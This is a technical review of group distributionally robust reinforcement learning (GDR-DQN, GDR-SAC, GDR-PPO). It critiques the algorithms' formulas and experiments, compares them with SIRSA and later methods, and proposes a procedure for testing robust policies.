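GDR-DQN uses deep Q-learning, in which a network $Q(b,s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ at belief $b$ and state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts this estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. GDR-DQN uses the lowest such value over the ambiguity set around the next belief $b'$:

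$$y = r + \gamma \min_{p:\, d_{TV}(p,\,b') \le \xi}\; \max_{a'} Q(p, s', a').$$

(Xu and colleagues' formula omits $\gamma$ and sums $Q$ over all actions, apparently as shorthand for this standard form.) GDR-SAC makes the same change to soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions such as joint torques. One network scores actions using the perturbed target, and another learns to choose actions with high scores.

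GDR-PPO uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it led to a higher return than a value network $V$ predicted. GDR-PPO subtracts the amount by which the predicted value would drop at the worst belief in the set:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} r_{t'} - V(b_t,s_t) - \Bigl[V(b_t,s_t) - \min_{p} V(p,s_t)\Bigr].$$

If the network predicts 8, the agent earns 9, and the worst belief has a value of 3, the ordinary advantage is 1 and the adjusted advantage is −4. Xu and colleagues intend the adjustment to steer the policy away from situations where a wrong belief would greatly reduce the agent's return.

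The printed formula does not reliably do so, because the drop depends on the belief and state but not on the action. Subtracting the same amount from every action's advantage leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, since the action probabilities sum to 1. The term can still have an effect because PPO limits the size of each update, but this is hard to predict. Subtracting the drop from the reward at every step would be closer to the stated aim, because it would penalize the earlier actions that led to the fragile situation.

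### Searching for a damaging belief

To find the worst belief, Xu and colleagues adapt the fast gradient sign method, a common way of finding small changes to an input that make a network perform badly. Each step picks one group at random, moves the probability of every other group by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the network's value, and adjusts the chosen group's probability to keep the total at 1. In the lunar lander, the step size is 0.02 and the search takes up to 50 steps.

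The rule is evidently meant to do that, but as printed it adds the sign of the gradient, which would raise the value, and its last step does not generally bring the total back to 1. Even with both points corrected, the search can raise the value instead of lowering it. Suppose the network's value for two groups is $10p_1 + 3p_2$ and the belief is (0.5, 0.5), so the value is 6.5. Moving the belief to (0.48, 0.52) lowers the value to 6.36, but moving it to (0.52, 0.48) raises the value to 6.64. Both gradients are positive, so their signs do not show which group is worse, and half the steps undo the other half.

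Comparing each gradient with the average gradient would solve this for two groups. With so few groups, one could also evaluate the network at a grid of beliefs. The 2023 conference version of the paper by Xu and colleagues notes that the method does not depend on the type of attack, so a better search could replace this one.

The search is meaningless when the network is untrained, because the network's gradients do not yet reflect which groups are difficult. Xu and colleagues therefore begin by training on exact group labels, meaning beliefs that give probability 1 to the true group. This teaches the network what return the agent can get when it is certain of the group, but it provides no examples of the mixed beliefs that the adversary mostly explores. In the HalfCheetah experiment, the return dropped as soon as this phase ended, then recovered to a higher level.

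### How the algorithm departs from the objective

The GDR-MDP objective keeps the policy fixed and changes the distribution of tasks, while the algorithm evaluates the value network at a different belief. The network's value at $p$ is the return of an agent that holds belief $p$ and acts on it. If the network is exact and the adversary acts only once, the lowest value over the set of allowed beliefs equals the robust value, by the minimax equality described earlier. In the two-task example, when the agent assigns probability $p$ to task A, its best expected payoff is the larger of $20p - 10$ and 3. With a nominal belief of 0.9 and a radius of 0.3, the lowest value is 3, the same payoff that a max-min agent guarantees by playing safe.

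A greedy agent with this exact network would still gamble. The final choice has no next belief to perturb, so the network learns the ordinary averages, 8 for the gamble and 3 for the safe action. The robust value of 3 affects only the previous decision. If the agent could take a sure 4 instead of going on to the final choice, it would take the 4, even though at the final choice it would accept the gamble, which it values at 8. A greedy policy also cannot reproduce a robust policy that has to randomize.

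The values can differ over longer episodes. Suppose each of five steps gives a reward of 10 in task A and 0 in task B, and the agent learns nothing about the task, so its belief in task A stays at 0.5. With a radius of 0.2, the GDR-MDP equation gives a worst-case reward of 3 at every step, for an undiscounted total of 15. In GDR-DQN, the value at the shifted belief of 0.3 includes a further shift to 0.1, so the shifts accumulate. The rewards are 5, 3, 1, 0 and 0, for a total of 9. Unless new evidence moves the belief back, a small radius can eventually have the same effect as planning for the worst group. GDR-PPO avoids this accumulation because its value network learns from unperturbed returns.

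Training in a simulator also provides some protection even without the adversary. If an agent with a belief of 0.9 in task A is right only 60% of the time, gambling at that belief earns an average of 2 instead of 8. With ordinary Q-learning, the agent learns from these rewards to choose the safe action. A policy trained on imperfect beliefs therefore already allows for the errors present in training, and the adversary is useful only if it prepares the policy for larger or different ones.

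### Three environments and five comparisons

| Environment | Algorithm | Groups | Tasks in each group | Radius $\xi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | GDR-DQN | 2 engine modes | 2 levels of engine power | 0.4 |
| HalfCheetah | GDR-SAC | 6, one for each joint that may fail | 3 torso masses | 0.2 |
| Google Research Football | GDR-PPO | 2 pairings of player types | 2 pairs of skill levels | 0.2 |

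HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner, and here one of its six joints does not respond to commands. In the football problem, three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. A good plan for midfielders attacking against a centre back is to pass to the wing and shoot, but centre backs attacking against a midfielder do better by running straight into the penalty area. Xu and colleagues widened this difference by adding random actions when a closely defended attacker used the plan suited to the other group.

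They compared GDR with five other training methods, each of which helps isolate one part of it:

- G-Exact trains on the true group label but receives noisy beliefs in the robustness test. It shows what happens when a policy has learned to rely on perfect labels.
- G-Belief trains on noisy beliefs without an adversary, so comparing it with GDR shows what the adversary adds.
- DR applies the adversary to beliefs about individual tasks, which tests the value of grouping.
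- No-Belief receives zeros in place of the belief. Its gap from G-Exact during training shows how much knowing the group is worth.
- State-R is the method mentioned earlier that perturbs the physical state instead of the belief and failed to learn.

### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues trained each method five times. In training, No-Belief always had a lower return than G-Exact, so knowing the group mattered. GDR reached a higher return than DR in every environment, and DR became unstable in LunarLander and HalfCheetah. GDR did about as well as the non-robust methods G-Exact and G-Belief in LunarLander. In football, it did slightly worse than G-Exact and better than G-Belief.

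In HalfCheetah, GDR earned more reward than G-Exact, which was given the true label. Xu and colleagues suggest that the perturbed beliefs helped training escape a poor local optimum. If so, some of GDR's advantage in this environment comes from better training rather than from robustness to belief error.

With noise added to the beliefs, GDR outperformed the other methods in HalfCheetah and football. The LunarLander results were less clear. GDR's average was above G-Exact's only at high noise and above DR's only at low noise, and the variation was large because a crash carries a heavy penalty.

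On the project's website, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2023) give success rates for football, based on 20 episodes of each of the four tasks:

| Noise level | GDR | DR | G-Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 79% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 66% | 40% |

With 80 episodes behind each figure, the gap between GDR and DR is about three standard errors at both noise levels. The figures are averages across tasks, and at a noise level of 0.6 GDR succeeded in every episode of one task but in 65% of the episodes of another. The website has no figures for G-Belief, the comparison that isolates the adversary's effect. The paper's curves show GDR above G-Belief in football, but the printed GDR-PPO formula does not explain why, since it leaves the average update unchanged.

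Xu and colleagues also varied the radius in HalfCheetah. Increasing it to 0.2 made the policy more robust, but a radius of 0.25 or more tended to destabilise training. This limit may depend more on the training method than on how much robustness is desirable, because errors in value estimates and the accumulation of shifts can both get worse as the set grows.

The paper's main text and appendix differ on how stable DR is. According to the main text, DR was unstable even with a radius of 0.05 and 300,000 steps of pretraining. According to the appendix, DR with a radius of 0.01 or 0.05 did not collapse and reached a non-negative return after a shorter pretraining phase. Both could be true, but it would be odd for longer pretraining to make DR less stable. The appendix also reports that GDR was more robust than DR across different radii, so the comparison does not depend entirely on the radius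 used in the main results.

### What the test leaves out

As in the bandit example, equal radii did not give the two adversaries equal strength. In HalfCheetah, under the printed definition of distance, a radius of 0.2 lets the group-level adversary move half of the probability in a uniform belief. The task-level adversary can move 78% of it, by concentrating a uniform belief over 18 tasks on four of them. The theorem discussed earlier implies that the group-level adversary would still be weaker under true total variation. DR's instability therefore results partly from the stronger attack. To test the effect of grouping alone, one could choose the two radii so that both adversaries lower the value of a reference policy by the same amount.

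The experiments also generated the agent's beliefs from the true group label, rather than having the agent infer its group from what it saw. The simulator sometimes replaced the true label with a random one, then turned the resulting label into a likelihood for Bayes' rule. (The printed formula makes the noise level the probability of keeping the true label, but the results make sense only if it is the probability of drawing a random one.) With two groups and a noise level of 0.6, the label is wrong 30% of the time, because a random label is correct half the time.

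The published description does not make clear whether the simulator draws a new label at every step or once per episode. If it draws one at every step, such errors soon cancel. After 20 steps, the belief favors the wrong group in only 1.7% of episodes, ignoring a further layer of noise that was also present in training, so the test mainly covers the early part of an episode. This fits Xu and colleagues' observation that GDR's performance fell significantly only when the belief was wrong for a large share of the steps. If the simulator draws the label once per episode, 30% of episodes contain a lasting error, which makes the test much harder.

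In either case, the errors do not depend on the agent's situation. A real inference module might regularly mistake one failed joint for the next one, or a heavy torso for a joint failure. Random labels do not test either error. The agent also receives evidence about its group whatever it does, so it never has to choose an action to learn about it. GDR handles random noise in the belief better than the alternatives, but the experiments do not test how it would handle a biased inference network.

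### The claim to be first

Xu and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the GDR-MDP is the first distributionally robust MDP formulation to model ambiguity over belief estimates in an adaptive setting. This claim is hard to accept without qualification, because RAMCP (2019) and FormulaZero (2020) had already combined learning about the task with planning against a set of beliefs.

Xu and colleagues cite both, and distinguish their own work from them by its task groups, and from FormulaZero also by its training in advance. It is easier to support the narrower claim that they combined an ambiguity set over beliefs about task groups with deep reinforcement learning before deployment.

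### A set around a point estimate

According to Xu and colleagues, the closest earlier work is SIRSA, from *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022). SIRSA describes a task by a list of numbers called its context, such as a robot's mass and the friction in its joints. An ensemble of four networks estimates the context from recent experience. The uncertainty set is centred on the average of their estimates and its width is their standard deviation, so it narrows when the networks agree.

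During training, a critic learns to predict the return of an action in a given context. The program samples 50 contexts from the set, ranks them by the critic's predictions for the policy's action, and trains the policy to improve the average prediction over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them. Because the action stays fixed while the context changes, this method is closer to the GDR-MDP's stated objective than GDR-DQN is. In the two-task example, the critic would evaluate the gamble separately in A and B. If the set contained both tasks, the agent would be cautious even at its final choice.

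However, the four networks can agree and still be wrong if they were all trained on data from the same faulty simulator. The set is then narrow but centered on the wrong values.

Xie and colleagues tested ten training runs per method on 20 new uncertainty sets, with 50 sampled environments from each. They compared SIRSA with a version that estimates the context in the same way but maximizes the average return, and with a policy that receives the true context:

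| Problem | Measure | Context estimate, average return | SIRSA | True context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Lowest of 50 returns | 3,774 | 4,146 | 4,246 |
| HalfCheetah | Mean return | 4,393 | 4,872 | 4,851 |
| Peg insertion | Lowest of 50 returns | 73.7 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Peg insertion | Mean return | 101.3 | 109.5 | 122.0 |

In the peg problem, a robot arm has time to try only one of two boxes, and the closer box accepts only small pegs. The policy that is given the true context does better on average than SIRSA but has a lower minimum, so its results are not an upper limit on both measures.

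The results for different values of $\alpha$ only partly support planning against bad contexts. SIRSA did best with $\alpha = 1$ in HalfCheetah and in Minitaur, a simulated four-legged robot. This setting averages over the set with no extra weight on the worst contexts. The advantage in the HalfCheetah rows therefore cannot come from risk aversion, and the gap in the minimum return is 1.1 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. In peg insertion, $\alpha = 0.5$ gave a minimum return of 83.4, compared with 73.5 for $\alpha = 1$, a gap of about 1.5 standard errors. The minimum of 50 returns reflects bad luck within an environment as well as difficult environments.

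Two further tests show more clearly when robustness and inference each help. In one, a point agent had to move around an obstacle. When the obstacle's size was unknown and the agent could learn it only by hitting the obstacle, a robust policy without inference had the better worst-case return. When the agent's speed was unknown, a single step revealed it, and the policy that inferred the context did better. In the other test, the true context lay outside the initial set. SIRSA and the version without risk aversion both lost performance more slowly than the robust methods without inference, so their advantage seems to have come from the ability to correct the estimate.

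### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods change how cautious the agent is as it learns. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) trains a policy in simulation, then adjusts its risk level after deployment according to how accurately the agent has estimated its environment. The agent is cautious at first and becomes more efficient later. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, keep the radius fixed throughout robust training.

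Measuring that accuracy is the difficult part. Han and Feng's encoder treats each observed transition as separate evidence and multiplies the resulting Gaussian distributions together. The product narrows with every transition, even if the encoder is biased and its output is centred on the wrong value, so the product's width can't be used to measure accuracy without a separate check.

Other work makes the task inference robust instead of the policy. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) starts with a fixed family of policies, each with its own code $z$, and a set of expert demonstrations. It selects the code whose policy best imitates the expert under the worst transition model within a given total variation distance of the nominal one. This approach could be combined with an ambiguity set around the belief, since it improves the estimate at the centre of the set.

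*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) examines tasks that call for opposite behavior, such as LunarLander with and without a flipped engine. These tasks are easy to tell apart in principle, but a small error in the inferred context can cause complete failure. A test on tasks that differ only gradually would miss such failures.

*Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (2025) avoids overly cautious policies by letting an episode-level adversary change only the prior, within a set defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

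An agent that plans for such an adversary may want to abandon its plan after an observation, as in the earlier betting example. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses an update rule meant to prevent this. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent retains the expected return from those futures as a constant added to each hypothesis.

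In the betting example, the agent planned to bet on whichever task an 80% accurate signal indicated. After a signal for A, the constant is 6 under the lowest prior, 0.2, and 0 under the highest, 0.8. The planned bet adds 0 under the lowest prior and 6 under the highest, so it scores 6 under both. Under the prior of 0.8, the signal has a probability of 0.68, and switching to the safe reward of 3 would score only 0.68 × 3 = 2.04, so the agent keeps to its plan.

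Aryal and colleagues report that their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learning agents in an environment with unknown probabilities. The agent is a proof of concept for problems without states, so it cannot yet replace GDR in tasks such as the lunar lander.

### A procedure for testing a robust policy

A useful test has to show which belief errors the policy can handle, and whether the adversary is responsible. The first step is to introduce different errors separately, since they have different effects over time:

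| Error | How to introduce it | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior | Start with a belief of 0.9 in one of two equally common groups, with correct likelihoods | Losses mainly early in the episode |
| Random likelihood error | Replace a fixed share of the evidence with random evidence | Recovery as evidence accumulates |
| Systematic likelihood error | Make evidence from one group look like evidence from another | Losses that persist or grow |
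| Timing error | Delay belief updates by a set number of steps | Wrong actions while the belief is out of date |

Another useful timing test is to change the group mid-episode, though this goes beyond the latent MDP. After these controlled tests, the designer should replace the simulated beliefs with those of the inference module that the agent will use. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) describes a suitable arrangement, in which a separate network estimates the context from observed transitions and passes the estimate to the policy. The network's mistakes then depend on what the agent does and observes.

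A test should compare the robust policy with at least three others. One receives no belief, one receives the true group in both training and testing, and one trains on the same nominal beliefs as the robust policy but without an adversary. If the first two earn about the same reward, the environment is a poor test, because knowing the group makes little difference. For instance, Xie and colleagues found that all their methods performed similarly in Minitaur, including the one given the true context.

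Han and Feng prove a related result for policies that ignore context. If two environments require different actions in the same state, and the wrong action loses at least $\delta$ in each, any such policy loses at least $\delta/2$ at that state in one of them. A robust policy that does no better than the policy without a belief gains nothing from its inference.

For each policy, the designer should report the return with correct beliefs, the average return over the tested errors, and the lowest average return for any combination of group and error. The lowest average will be biased downward if the designer uses the same episodes to find the worst combination and to measure its return. If ten combinations are equally difficult and each estimate has a standard error of 5, the lowest estimate will be about 8 too low on average. Measuring the worst combination again on new episodes removes this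 bias. The designer should also choose the radius using different errors from those in the final test, and repeat the whole comparison over several training runs.

With two or three groups, the designer can also check the adversary directly by evaluating the value network on a grid of beliefs and seeing whether the gradient search finds the lowest value. If it doesn't, training at a radius of 0.2 may provide much less protection than that radius should.

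The radius is probably too large if the policy chooses the same actions whatever belief it receives, even though the best action differs between groups. Another sign is that increasing the radius lowers the return with correct beliefs without raising the worst return. Unstable training can mean that the radius is too large, but a smaller step size or longer pretraining may stabilize it.

If the radius is too small, the policy behaves almost the same as one trained without an adversary and does no better when beliefs are wrong. The radius may also be too small if belief errors measured in the simulator often exceed it, or if returns drop sharply once they do. If the policy fails even when errors are within the radius, the cause is more likely to be the value network, the search for the worst belief, or wrong task weights within a group, and a larger radius may not help.
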